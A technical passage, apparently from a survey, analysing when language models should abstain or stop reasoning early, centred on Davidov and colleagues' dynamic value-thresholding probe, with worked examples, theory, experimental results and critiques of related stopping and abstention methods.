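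Early information about difficulty can also guide how much computation to spend on a question. Zhou and colleagues sampled attempts until 32 showed high certainty over their first 1,000 tokens, or until they had 256 attempts. Questions on which the model was often uncertain therefore got more attempts. With a simple majority vote over the answers, accuracy was 78.4 percent, compared with 78.7 percent for 256 attempts at every question, and the method used about 82 percent fewer tokens. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, since 32 attempts at every question would have cut the tokens by about 88 percent. Still, the method uses early certainty to make a decision about the question, which is the kind of decision this signal can best support.

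## When to stop: comparing expected success with the value of abstaining

A monitor whose estimated chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.4 still needs a rule for deciding whether to stop. Davidov and colleagues derive one by treating generation as a decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. Their rule stops an attempt as soon as the chance of a correct final answer falls below the value of abstaining. With perfect forecasts, this does at least as well as never abstaining or applying the same test only at the prompt. It can do worse than a monitor that waits before deciding, unless the tokens saved by stopping early are worth more than the benefit of waiting.

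### Abstention as an extra token

In a decision process, each action leads from one state to another and may earn a reward. Here the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the choice of the next token. The model's token probabilities are its policy, the rule that selects actions. The reward is zero until the response ends, when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The expected reward from an unfinished response is therefore its value V, the probability that the final answer will be correct.

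Davidov and colleagues add one more action, an abstention token. It ends generation immediately and earns a fixed reward r, the fallback value. Suppose the fallback is a stronger model that would be right 70 percent of the time, and that calling it costs as much as a tenth of a correct answer is worth. Then r is 0.6. (The full theory also includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is common in training. The formulas here leave it out, as Davidov and colleagues do when they turn to correctness at inference.)

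The average reward over all questions is

J = αr + (1 − α)S

Here α is the abstention rate and S is the system's accuracy on the questions it answers, or selective accuracy. Abstaining contributes αr to J, and answering contributes (1 − α)S. For the earlier system, which abstained on 20 of 100 questions, a fallback value of 0.3 gives J = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.66.

Older work on selective classification, where a classifier may decline to label an input, usually sets a limit on α and maximises S within it. This limit is awkward to apply during generation because it covers all questions together, while the monitor has to decide about one prefix at a time. With a fixed reward for abstaining, each decision depends only on the current prefix.

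An operator can also adjust r to control how often the model abstains. A higher r stops more attempts and leaves only the most promising ones, which normally raises selective accuracy. Davidov and colleagues write that a lower r gives higher selective accuracy, but in their own experiments selective accuracy rises with the abstention rate.

### The rule and its shortcut

The best decision at any prefix is to abstain if continuing is worth less than r. But the worth of continuing depends on when the system would abstain later, and the rule is supposed to settle exactly that. Davidov and colleagues break the circle by valuing each prefix as if the model would always run to the end:

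abstain if V(x, y₁…yₜ) < r; otherwise generate the next token

Before every token, including the first, dynamic value-thresholding compares expected success with the value of abstaining. In the example of halving 24, the system stops after the multiplication sign if abstaining is worth 0.5, because expected success drops to 0.27 there. It would continue if abstaining were worth 0.25.

The shortcut can undervalue continuing because it leaves out the option of abstaining later.

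### Two questions and four rules

Suppose the fallback value is 0.5 and two questions are equally common. Each response is 1,000 tokens long, and its value changes once, at token 500. The value then stays the same until the last token settles the answer, when it is too late to abstain.

Question A starts with a 0.8 probability of success. At token 500, this rises to 0.95 with probability 0.8 or falls to 0.2 with probability 0.2. Question B starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.8 with probability 1/3 or falls to 0.2 with probability 2/3. In both cases, the average after the change equals the starting value, as it must for a true probability.

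A prompt-only rule answers A, for an average reward of 0.8, and abstains on B, for 0.5. The mean is 0.65.

The dynamic rule also abstains on B at once. On A, it starts every attempt, then stops those whose expected success falls to 0.2. The expected value on A is now 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, and the mean rises to 0.68.

A third system checks the value only at token 500, not at the prompt. It earns the same 0.86 on A. On B it continues the one third of attempts whose value has risen to 0.8 and abstains on the others, which earns 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.6. Its mean over A and B is 0.73.

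| Rule | Abstention rate α | Selective accuracy S | Average reward J | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 0% | 60% | 0.60 | 1,000 |
| Prompt only | 50% | 80% | 0.65 | 500 |
| Dynamic | 60% | 95% | 0.68 | 450 |
| Check at token 500 only | 43% | 91% | 0.73 | 783 |

The dynamic rule gets a higher reward than the prompt-only rule and uses fewer tokens. It also has the highest selective accuracy of the four, but the single check at token 500 gets a higher reward. This difference in reward comes entirely from question B, where some attempts would have recovered if the system had let them start.

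Davidov and colleagues argue in an appendix that their rule satisfies a necessary condition for optimal stopping, that a system abstain only when continuing is worth less than r. Question B is a counterexample, because the rule abstains even though continuing to token 500 and then applying the same rule is worth 0.6, more than the 0.5 from abstaining. The appendix treats the value after an abstention as zero, but the condition concerns the value of continuing now with the option to abstain later.

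### Guarantees and their conditions

The theoretical results all assume that the monitor has access to the true value V of every prefix. The first is that the dynamic rule, which abstains exactly when V is below r, never earns less than the unmonitored model, and never less than r. It earns strictly more than the unmonitored model whenever that model can reach a prefix with a value below r. The proof works backwards from the end of the response. At the last decision, the rule earns the larger of V and r. One token earlier, it either stops and earns r, which is more than V, or continues to prefixes that are each worth at least as much as they were without abstention. The same argument applies at each earlier token, back to the prompt.

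The proofs also give the exact size of the gain. Each time the rule stops an attempt, it gains r minus the attempt's value at that moment. In the example, half of all attempts are at question B, and stopping them gains 0.1 each. Another tenth are attempts at question A whose value falls to 0.2, and stopping them gains 0.3 each. The total gain is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08, the difference between 0.60 and 0.68.

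The dynamic rule and a prompt-only threshold make the same decision at the prompt, so the dynamic rule's advantage is the gain from its later stops, here 0.03. The dynamic rule is strictly better if some attempts start at or above r and later fall below it. This comparison assumes perfect forecasts and does not penalize either rule for the tokens it uses.

Against a check at one fixed position, the guarantee is weaker. Write V_k for the value at the checkpoint. Proposition 4.4 in the paper then amounts to

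J(dynamic) ≥ J(checkpoint) − E[recovery]

where recovery is max(V_k − r, 0) for an attempt that the dynamic rule stopped before the checkpoint, and zero for any other attempt. It measures how far above r the stopped attempt would have climbed by then. In the example, half of the attempts are at question B, a third of those recover, and they exceed the fallback value by 0.3. The term is ½ × ⅓ × 0.3 = 0.05, exactly the gap between 0.73 and 0.68.

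The recovery term is zero if no prefix that falls below r can be back above it at the checkpoint. The theory's guarantee that the dynamic rule does at least as well as the checkpoint holds only under that condition. In their plain-language summary for the ICML conference, Davidov and colleagues omit the condition and say that the rule beats fixed-time alternatives. In their slides, they mention it but still conclude that the rule beats every fixed position. Question B shows that the condition cannot be dropped.

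The condition is hard to meet when the checkpoint is late. A prefix with a value of 0.27 ends correctly 27 percent of the time, and in those cases its value must rise to 1 by the end. So for a checkpoint near the end, a low-value prefix is unable to recover only if its value is zero. The possible loss is limited, though. An attempt stopped at value v can contribute at most v × (1 − r) to the recovery term, and it contributes that much if the outcome is already certain at the checkpoint. With a fallback value r of 0.5, this is less than 0.25 per stopped attempt.

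Another result limits how much the rule can gain over never abstaining. Let L be the largest change in value that a single token can cause, and let α₁ be the share of attempts that the rule stops at the prompt. Then

J(dynamic) − J(never abstain) ≤ α₁r + (α − α₁)L

When the rule stops an attempt partway through, the value was at least r one token earlier, so the shortfall below r cannot exceed one token's change. In the example, L is 0.6 and the bound is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.31, well above the actual gain of 0.08. (L has to leave out the token that ends a response, because the paper defines the value of a finished response as zero.)

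The second part of the bound also limits the advantage over a prompt-only rule. Suppose no token changes the value by more than 0.02, and the monitor stops a fifth of all attempts partway through. Watching then adds at most 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 to the average reward. When the value drifts slowly, the rule stops when abstaining and continuing are almost equally good, so it saves tokens but gains very little reward. It gains much more when the value drops suddenly. The resampled curves in *Forking Fast*, which tracked answers rather than correctness, mostly stayed flat or drifted, with sharp changes at a few tokens. If values behave the same way, most of the gain in reward will come from a minority of attempts.

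### A perfect model leaves nothing to monitor

Davidov and colleagues also prove that the rule is the best possible if the underlying model is optimal. Optimal here means that the model earns the highest expected reward of any policy for choosing tokens, with no restriction on the policy's size or knowledge. If any sequence of tokens within the length limit would earn a reward of 1, such a model always writes one.

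The proof also implies that the value stays constant along every path an optimal model can follow, because the model only takes tokens that keep the best achievable outcome within reach. With right-or-wrong rewards, the value is 1 if the question has a reachable correct answer and 0 if it does not. Since the value at token 500 would be the same as at the prompt, a decision based on the prompt alone would earn just as much reward. The theorem therefore establishes that dynamic abstention is optimal in a case where monitoring adds nothing.

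The result does not carry over to a model that is only the best of its size. The proof requires improving the model at one prefix without changing it anywhere else, which may be impossible in a real network with shared parameters. For the imperfect models people use, the rule improves on never abstaining, but a rule that waits longer before abstaining may do better.

### Why early stopping needs a price on tokens

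The other consequence is that postponing abstention to the end never lowers the expected reward, because J has no penalty for generating tokens. Suppose stopping an attempt now would earn r. The system could instead let the attempt finish, then keep the answer if its chance of being right is at least r and abstain otherwise. This earns at least r on average, and more when that chance exceeds r.

The argument assumes that the fallback is worth as much later as it is now. It also assumes that the later forecast is calibrated and uses everything the earlier one used, but the forecast need not be perfect. In the example, a system that could check finished answers perfectly would earn 0.9 on question A and 0.7 on question B, for a mean of 0.80. This beats every rule in the table but requires generating all 1,000 tokens every time.

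Early stopping is therefore worthwhile only if it saves tokens or time. Davidov and colleagues present saved computation as a main purpose of their method and measure it, but J does not include it. One remedy is to subtract a penalty λ for each token. Without the penalty, the check at token 500 scores 0.05 higher than the dynamic rule but uses 333 more tokens on average, so the two score the same when λ is 0.00015. The check still scores higher when λ is 0.0001 (0.652 against 0.635), but lower when λ is 0.0002 (0.573 against 0.590).

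With such a price, the best achievable reward W from a prefix satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the worth of a state through the worth of the states that can follow it:

W(prefix) = max{ r, E[W(prefix plus one token)] − λ }

If the system can still withhold a finished response, W is the larger of r and the chance that the answer is right. The system should abstain when r is larger. This rule accounts for later chances to abstain, which the simple threshold on V ignores.

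In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) use an equation of this form to decide, after each paragraph of reasoning, whether to make the model stop and answer immediately. The first term is the chance that an immediate answer would be right, instead of r. They prove that stopping when that chance reaches a fixed threshold can be arbitrarily worse than the best rule.

The proof uses two equally common prefixes. An immediate answer from either one would be right only, say, 1 percent of the time. The first prefix needs one more token to reach the correct answer, while the second will run for nine more tokens and still fail. With a penalty of 0.1 per token, the best policy continues from the first and answers immediately from the second, for an average reward of (0.9 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.455. A fixed threshold must treat both prefixes the same way, so its average reward is at most 0.01.

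A threshold on V would distinguish these two prefixes, because V refers to the eventual answer, but it has a similar weakness. Suppose question C has a value of 0.4 at the start and stays there until the last token. The threshold rule abstains on both B and C. If the penalty per token is small, it is worth watching B for 500 tokens, since a third of its attempts rise to 0.8. Watching C never helps. A good stopping rule should take into account how much the forecast is likely to move, and how soon, as well as its present level. The loss here cannot be arbitrarily large, at least when there is no penalty for tokens, because the threshold rule always earns at least r and no rule can earn more than 1.

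*STARE* (2026), a method for agents that answer questions about long videos, suggests a way to understand the threshold rule. It revises a stopping policy by stopping wherever stopping now is at least as good as continuing under that policy. This revision never makes the policy worse if the features that describe the run contain all the relevant information. Davidov and colleagues' rule amounts to one such revision of a policy that never abstains. In the two-question example, a second revision starts from the dynamic rule. Continuing with B is now worth 0.6 instead of 0.4, so the new policy lets B start, and the average reward rises from 0.68 to 0.73.

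Ehab and colleagues skip the separate steps and train a stopping policy directly on accuracy minus a penalty for tokens used. On GSM8K, with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the policy cut the average reasoning length from 1,219 tokens to 496, while accuracy fell from 88.7 to 88.0 percent. A probe with a fixed threshold on correctness used 724 tokens and reached 87.5 percent. On the much harder AIME problems, the policy saved only 7 percent of the tokens. With GPT-OSS-20B on a set of 500 MATH problems, it saved about a third of the tokens but lost nearly three points of accuracy.

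That approach needs a new policy for every token price. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by separating the forecast from the decision. Its probe predicts whether an immediate answer would be right, whether the final answer will be right (V), whether any later answer will be right, and whether the immediate and final answers will agree. None of these predictions depends on the token price, so an operator can train the probe once and fit a small linear rule on top of it for each price.

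On five sets of mathematics problems from outside its training data, this method saved 41 percent of the tokens with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 51 percent with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, without loss of accuracy. Training for five token prices on the OLMo model took about one fifty-fifth of the GPU time that Ehab and colleagues' method needed. In both methods the system answers when it stops, so these savings do not measure how well abstention would work. The separation would be just as useful for abstention, since the probability of success does not depend on the token price.

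Another option is to forecast how the expected reward will change with the number of further reasoning tokens. *Re-FORC* (Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues, 2025) trains a small add-on to make this forecast, and stops when the expected gain no longer justifies the extra computation. Stopping unpromising attempts in this way used up to 26 percent less computation than a fixed budget, at the same accuracy.

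A penalty per token also affects the decision at the prompt. *Nice Fold or Hero Call* (2026) trains a model to weigh its chance of solving a question against the penalties for failed attempts and token use. Before it starts, the model therefore has to estimate both its chance of success and how many tokens it will need. A system that never abstains later should stop at any point where V < r + λ × (expected remaining tokens). With a fallback value of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.0001 per token, V must be at least 0.6 when 1,000 tokens remain and 0.51 when 100 remain. If V is 0.55, the system should therefore abstain at the prompt if it expects to need 1,000 tokens, but should finish an attempt that has only 100 left.

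### When the fallback's value varies

The theory uses the same r for every question and every prefix. Davidov and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting r depend on the state, since it may be worth continuing when the model has nearly solved a question, even at moderate confidence.

The difference can be large when the fallback is another model, because the same questions are often hard for both. Suppose the stronger model has a 0.9 chance of answering question A correctly and a 0.1 chance of answering question B correctly. Its average is 0.5, the fallback value in the example, but the threshold rule makes the wrong decision on both questions. The weaker model starts answering A with a 0.8 chance of success, although the stronger model would do better, and it hands over B, where its own chance of 0.4 is four times the stronger model's. A system that forecasts each model's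 success separately, like the routers that Lugoloobi and colleagues built, can compare the two forecasts for each question.

### Learning the value from finished answers

In practice the monitor has to estimate V, and resampling continuations from every prefix takes far too much computation. Davidov and colleagues instead let the model answer each training question in full, mark the final answer right or wrong, and give every prefix of that response the same label. If the answer is wrong, even the prompt and the first few correct steps get a label of 0.

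These labels look crude, but the errors average out. Suppose 100 training attempts pass through equivalent prefixes and 27 of them end correctly. The probe has to give all of them the same estimate p. Davidov and colleagues train it with binary cross-entropy, which for a label of 1 or 0 is

loss = −label × log p − (1 − label) × log(1 − p)

The average loss over the 100 attempts is lowest at p = 0.27, the value of the prefix. Training changes only the small two-layer probe, not the language model.

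```
TRAINING
for each training question x:
    generate a full response y with the language model
    label ← 1 if the final answer is correct, else 0

for each pass over the data:
    for each response y:
        loss ← 0
        for t = 0, 1, 2, ... while the response is unfinished:
            h ← hidden state after x and the first t tokens of y
            p ← probe(h)
            loss ← loss − label × log(p) − (1 − label) × log(1 − p)
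        update the probe to reduce the loss

ANSWERING A NEW QUESTION x
t ← 0
while t < length limit:
    h ← hidden state after x and the t tokens written so far
    if probe(h) < r:
        stop and use the fallback
    sample the next token
    if it ends the response:
        return the response
    t ← t + 1
return the response
```

All the hidden states come from text the model has already written, so the method needs one response per training example and no extra sampling at each prefix. Training the probe took 10 to 40 hours, compared with 2 to 4 hours for a version that learned only from the first token.

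Davidov and colleagues prove that this training recovers the true value if some setting of the probe can represent it exactly, but a probe with about ten thousand parameters will rarely be able to. The result also requires the training responses to come from the same model, sampling settings and mix of questions as in use. The prefixes of one response share a single outcome, so a 1,000-token response gives the probe 1,000 examples but only one independent result. The loss is also summed over all positions, so long responses count for more than short ones. This can skew the probe towards long responses, which are more often wrong, but only if the probe cannot represent the true value.

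Errors in the estimates are more dangerous for a dynamic rule than for a single check, because one low estimate is enough to end an attempt. Suppose an attempt has a true value of 0.8 throughout, the threshold is 0.5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single check would stop the attempt by mistake about once in 740 times. With 500 checks, the chance of a mistaken stop is almost half. The real chance would be lower, because errors at neighbouring tokens are usually similar. Even so, with these errors a dynamic rule is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as a prompt-only rule.

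Davidov and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing the threshold from data. They run the probe over a held-out set of attempts, record each attempt's lowest estimate, and set the threshold so that the desired share of these lowest estimates falls below it. The threshold therefore already allows for the usual number of chance dips. Because it is set by rank, the estimates need not be calibrated unless the operator starts from the actual value of the fallback.

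## What monitoring every token gained in experiments

Davidov and colleagues compared their monitor with prompt-only decisions on two small open-weight models. Monitoring every token gave the highest selective accuracy at every abstention rate, with the largest advantage on hard problems. When the system withheld 90 percent of its answers to olympiad problems, one model got 64 percent of the remaining answers right, against 34 percent with the best prompt-only method. This is the most direct test so far of whether monitoring an answer during generation works better than deciding from the prompt alone. However, it does not show what the monitor detected, and the prompt-only methods were probably weaker than they could have been.

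### Two models and two sets of problems

Davidov and colleagues tested Phi-3-mini, which has about 4 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Without abstaining, the models correctly answer 87 and 88 percent of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, respectively, and 16 and 43 percent of the competition problems in OlympiadBench. The researchers used 80 percent of the data for training and 20 percent for testing. Their monitor reads the hidden state of the model's last layer at every token.

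They compared it with three other methods:

- A probe with the same two-layer design reads the hidden state at a single position.
- In self-assessment, the prompt asks the model whether it can answer correctly, and the system compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
- A fine-tuned copy of the model has extra tokens for abstaining and not abstaining, and the system compares their probabilities.

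Each method decided either at the prompt or at a fixed token, which was token 20 on GSM8K and token 100 on OlympiadBench. Davidov and colleagues call both positions arbitrary and argue that having to choose one is a weakness of fixed-position methods.

The results are averages over five retrainings of the probe with different random seeds. The spread between seeds shows how much the results vary with chance in training, but not with the choice of test problems. Davidov and colleagues do not report the size of the mathematics test sets. At 90 percent abstention, a set of 1,000 problems would leave 100 answers, and a selective accuracy of 64 percent would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A set of 200 problems would leave 20 answers, and the standard error would be about 11 points.

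The paper also does not report the decoding temperature or the number of attempts per question. With greedy decoding, random sampling would not have affected the results. One appendix may describe an earlier round of work, because its models and fixed thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 don't match those in the main experiments.

### Accuracy at the same abstention rate

The table gives selective accuracy on OlympiadBench when each system abstains on 90 percent of the questions.

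| Model | No abstention | Best prompt-only method | Best method at token 100 | Monitoring every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

GSM8K left less room for improvement. For both models, selective accuracy with the monitor rose from 92 percent at 10 percent abstention to 99 percent at 90 percent abstention. At 70 percent abstention, it was 97.5 percent for Phi-3 and 99.0 percent for Qwen, compared with 87.1 and 88.5 percent for the best methods at token 20.

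The gains on the two sets are about the same size when counted per question. Out of 1,000 olympiad problems, Phi-3 would answer 100 and get 64 right with the monitor, 30 more than the 34 it would get right with the best prompt-only method. Out of 1,000 GSM8K problems at 70 percent abstention, each model would answer 300 and make about 31 fewer mistakes with the monitor than with the best method at token 20.

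High abstention rates also discard many correct answers. Phi-3 would have solved 160 of the 1,000 olympiad problems, but the monitor delivers only 64 of those correct answers and withholds the other 96. If the fallback value is 0.5, the average reward is 0.514 with the monitor and 0.484 with the best prompt-only method. Sending every question to the fallback would give 0.500, so the prompt-only method would do worse than not using Phi-3 at all.

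Davidov and colleagues also estimated the average reward. Because the predictions made at the prompt and at the moment of stopping were somewhat miscalibrated, they chose an abstention rate rather than a fallback value, then used the actual outcomes of attempts near the threshold to estimate the corresponding fallback value. Monitoring gave a higher average reward than every baseline at the same estimated fallback value. An operator can avoid the miscalibration problem by also choosing an abstention rate, since thresholds set on half of the test data gave the intended rate on the other half to within about 1.2 percentage points on average.

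### Tokens saved and the timing of stops

At 10 percent abstention, the monitor saved 63 to 86 percent as many tokens as the prompt-only probe, and at 90 percent abstention, 92 to 95 percent as many. Davidov and colleagues describe this in their slides as "up to 95% token savings", but the figure is a share of what the prompt-only probe saves. If that probe saves 90 percent of all tokens, the monitor saves 83 to 86 percent.

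The monitor usually stopped early. At 10 percent abstention, it stopped on average before the halfway point of the full response, and at 90 percent, in the first 15 percent. At abstention rates of 60 to 80 percent, it stopped after an average of 16 to 34 tokens, or a sentence or two. On OlympiadBench, the methods that decided at token 100 therefore usually used more of the attempt than the monitor had when it stopped, but they were still less accurate.

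A small number of late stops could account for the monitor's whole advantage. The low average stopping point therefore doesn't establish that the monitor mostly detects hard questions, even though a model can hardly have gone wrong after 20 tokens. For Qwen on 1,000 GSM8K problems at 70 percent abstention, the monitor and the best method at token 20 each withhold 700 answers, and the monitor catches about 32 more failures, fewer than 5 percent of its stops. If 5 percent of the stops came at token 200 and the rest at token 15, the average would be 24 tokens, well within the reported range.

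Some of those late stops may come after the model has written its answer, because the monitor keeps running until the response ends. On GSM8K, *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* found much more information about correctness just before the final answer than in the first steps. Part of the monitor's accuracy could therefore come from checking nearly finished answers, which saves almost no tokens. Davidov and colleagues did not include a probe that reads only the finished response, so their results don't show how much accuracy such a check can achieve by itself.

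### Other data, added noise and toxic text

Davidov and colleagues also trained the probe on one set of problems and tested it on the other. A probe trained on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. The gap was slightly larger when the probe was trained on OlympiadBench and tested on GSM8K, but both transferred probes beat every baseline. Davidov and colleagues conclude that the probe detects general properties of reasoning quality. The result makes it unlikely that the probe relied mainly on remembered questions or on the vocabulary of one benchmark. But both sets are mathematics, and signs that a problem is difficult could transfer between them just as well as signs of poor reasoning.

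A robustness test added random noise to the probe's estimates. Noise as large as the typical spread between attempts' lowest estimates reduced selective accuracy on GSM8K by 1 to 2 percent, and twice as much noise reduced it by 7 to 9 percent. Noise reduced accuracy more on OlympiadBench. The monitor still beat never abstaining at every noise level, though that is easier than beating a prompt-only rule.

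In the last test, Qwen continued 500 sentence beginnings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts that can lead models to write offensive text, and Anthropic's model Claude judged whether each full sentence was toxic. Another 500 beginnings served as training data. At 30 percent abstention, none of the sentences the monitor let through were toxic. The best prompt-only method, self-assessment, needed 60 percent abstention for the same result.

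Monitoring every token has an advantage here because an offensive word is visible as soon as the model writes it, while the sentence beginning in the prompt may be harmless. A filter on the finished sentence would have the same advantage, and the model would generate few extra tokens because these outputs are only a sentence long. The test did not include such a filter.

### What the gain might consist of

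In the published controls, the probe was retrained five times, which makes it unlikely that the accuracy gain came from a lucky probe, and the transfer test is evidence against memorised questions. Calibration can't explain the gain, because the threshold depends only on how the attempts rank by their lowest estimates. At least four other explanations remain untested, and more than one could be true.

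The gain may come from detecting mistakes in the attempt, which is the explanation that would most clearly justify monitoring during generation. Earlier within-question tests suggest this is unlikely in the first few dozen tokens but plausible near the end.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested how well a similar probe handles different kinds of failure. They restarted two Qwen3 models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, from many points in their failed attempts at hard mathematics problems, usually 8 or 16 times per point. The restarts separated questions that were out of reach from the start, attempts that could still have succeeded until the end, and attempts that a single step had ruined. Out-of-reach questions were the most common cause of failure, and fewer than half of the failed attempts could have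 succeeded from the start.

Like the monitor, their probe learned from whether the final answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used eleven features of the text. But when the larger model finished an attempt that a single step had ruined, its probe still gave the attempt at least an even chance of being correct 81 percent of the time. For failed attempts that could have succeeded until the end, the figure was 47 percent. A probe can therefore rank attempts fairly well overall and still miss most of those ruined by a single step.

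The probe did respond somewhat to these steps. In the larger model, its estimate was lower at the fatal step than at other steps in similar positions. A monitor whose threshold depends on rank might catch some of these dips even when the estimate stays above 0.5. But the fatal steps mostly came late, so stopping there would save few tokens. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that reasoning usually first became invalid early in an attempt, because a model can often recover from its first error.

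The monitor may measure the question's difficulty more accurately because it takes many readings. Suppose each reading is the question's difficulty plus independent, normally distributed noise, and a single reading has an AUROC of 0.67. The lowest of ten readings varies less than one reading, so its AUROC would be about 0.77. Neighbouring tokens give similar readings, so the real benefit per token would be smaller, but a response has hundreds of tokens. The model's first steps may also reveal difficulty that the prompt's hidden state does not show clearly.

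The monitor stops an attempt the first time its estimate falls below the threshold, so a longer attempt has more chances to be stopped. Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. According to *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that length alone predicted correctness on 500 MATH problems with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 for eight models.

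Even a probe that outputs pure noise could benefit from this. Suppose every right answer takes 300 tokens and every wrong one 600, and the estimate has the same small, independent chance of falling below the threshold at each token. If a right answer survives to the end with probability q, a wrong one survives with probability q², because it has to pass twice as many checks. For Qwen on OlympiadBench, which gets 43 percent right, an abstention rate of 90 percent requires

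0.43q + 0.57q² = 0.1

This gives q ≈ 0.186, and the selective accuracy is 0.43 × 0.186 / 0.1, or about 80 percent. The same calculation for Phi-3 gives 42 percent. Both figures are higher than the best baselines in the table, although the probe in this example has no information about the question or the attempt.

The real monitor's results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. At the same abstention rate, it stopped on average less than 15 percent of the way through the response, compared with about 30 percent in the example, and it was more accurate. Extra chances could still add to a genuine signal and make the monitor more accurate in practice, although a simple limit on the number of tokens might achieve the same gain without a probe.

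**A weak prompt-only baseline.** The two probes had the same design, but the prompt-only probe was trained on one position per response, while the monitor was trained on all of them. Both made three passes over the data at the same learning rate, which may have been too little training for the prompt-only probe. The prompt-only probe was also restricted to the last layer, whereas Lugoloobi and colleagues chose the best layer and token position for each of their probes.

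Selective accuracies give rough AUROCs if we assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width. On OlympiadBench, the AUROC is then about 0.67 for the best prompt-only methods on both models, and about 0.85 for the monitor on Phi-3 and 0.83 on Qwen. Lugoloobi and colleagues reached about 0.85 on MATH from the prompt alone. The comparison is loose because MATH covers a wide range of difficulty, which makes prediction easier, but a much better prompt-only probe may still be possible.

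On GSM8K, the methods that checked only at token 20 barely improved on random abstention. When they abstained on 70 percent of the problems, accuracy on the rest was almost the same as the models' overall accuracy. Token 20 may be an especially bad point for a single check, or the trained methods may have needed more training. In the toxicity test, self-assessment, which needed no training, beat the baselines trained on only 500 examples.

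The monitor's probe already produces an estimate before the first token, so Davidov and colleagues could test that estimate alone as a prompt-only rule without new data. If it did much better than the separately trained probe, part of the reported gain would come from training rather than from monitoring every token.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive test needs many attempts at each question, sampled at a stated temperature, and no question should appear in both the training set and the test set. This is feasible with a small model. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) uses 100 attempts by Qwen3-8B at each of 60 AIME problems, sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Sixty problems are probably too few to train a good predictor of difficulty, so the training set should contain many more questions, even if that means fewer attempts at each.

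The prompt-only predictor should learn from the same attempts as the monitor. Its target should be each question's success rate, which is more informative than a single right or wrong answer. It should also be able to use any layer and train until it stops improving. Researchers could then compare four systems at the same abstention rates:

| System | Information it can use |
|---|---|
| Prompt-only predictor | Difficulty visible in the prompt |
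| Token limit | How long the attempt has already run |
| Averaged monitor | Difficulty that appears during writing, and length |
| Full monitor | All of the above, and signs specific to the attempt |

The averaged monitor would replace each estimate with the average of the estimates at the same token in the other attempts at that question that are still running. It could therefore detect that a question is harder than it looked, but not that this attempt has gone wrong. It could never run in practice, because it needs many attempts at the same question. Averaging also removes noise, so the averaged monitor might beat the full monitor. Comparing the two would therefore not be enough to measure information about the attempt.

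Within-question scoring measures that information directly. Researchers would take every attempt that reaches token 100, record its lowest estimate up to that point, and calculate the AUROC only between right and wrong attempts at the same question. Each attempt would have had the same number of checks, so longer attempts would have no extra chances to produce a low estimate. An AUROC above 0.5 would show that the estimates up to token 100 contain information about the attempt itself. Repeating the test at later tokens would show whether this information is available early enough to save much computation.

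The probe may also have learned to lower its estimate as the text gets longer, regardless of its content. *U-Space* used a method that could test this. It kept the question and answer fixed, inserted extra reasoning tokens between them, and measured how various uncertainty scores changed. If the probe's estimate fell in such a test, the added text would be the cause, since the answer and its correctness stay the same.

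For software agents, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) already uses controls of this kind. Predictors that read an agent's run had pooled AUROCs of only 0.62 to 0.63, not significantly better than predictions from run length and model identity. The predictors did not help identify failed runs once the researchers controlled for task difficulty and model identity.

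## Questions that turn out to have no answer

Some questions have no right answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) sort them into six kinds. The answer may be unknown to anyone, out of date or a matter of opinion. Alternatively, the question may rest on a false premise, the background may lack a needed fact, or the user's intent may be unclear. They created unanswerable questions by deleting all but the last sentence of word problems. A problem about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs becomes "How much in dollars does she make every day at the farmers' market?"

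Whether a question is answerable depends only on the prompt. The system should abstain on every attempt at the egg question, whichever tokens it samples, so a monitor has no sampling luck to detect. A partial answer can help only in the way it helps with buried difficulty. While working on the problem, the model may write down what is missing, which is easier for a monitor to detect than the gap in the prompt.

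### Counting phrases of doubt

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, built a monitor that uses only the model's written reasoning, in which it counts phrases such as "missing information". To find suitable phrases, they had four models answer 200 GSM8K problems, with each problem given once in full and once as only its final question. They then trained classifiers to distinguish the two sets of responses by their two- to four-word phrases, ignoring common words but keeping negations.

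Across five rounds of training on different parts of the data, 740 phrases were useful in every round. Many were ordinary wording such as "original problem", so Xie and colleagues kept only the 102 that express impossibility ("cannot determine"), speculation ("educated guess") or insufficiency ("not specify"). They left out phrases built around "maybe" and "wait", which also occur in reasoning about well-posed questions. Adding these did not consistently help and sometimes caused more false alarms.

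Some of the 102 phrases also appear when nothing is missing, so one occurrence is not enough to stop the model. The monitor first measures how often they occur in the model's responses to well-posed questions, and needs no examples of unanswerable ones. It then checks each new response every 250 tokens, using one of two rules.

**The Maxwise rule.** This rule uses the density of phrases, which is their number so far divided by the number of tokens so far. For each of n calibration responses, Xie and colleagues record the highest density at any check. They sort these n values from lowest to highest and set the threshold at position

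k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

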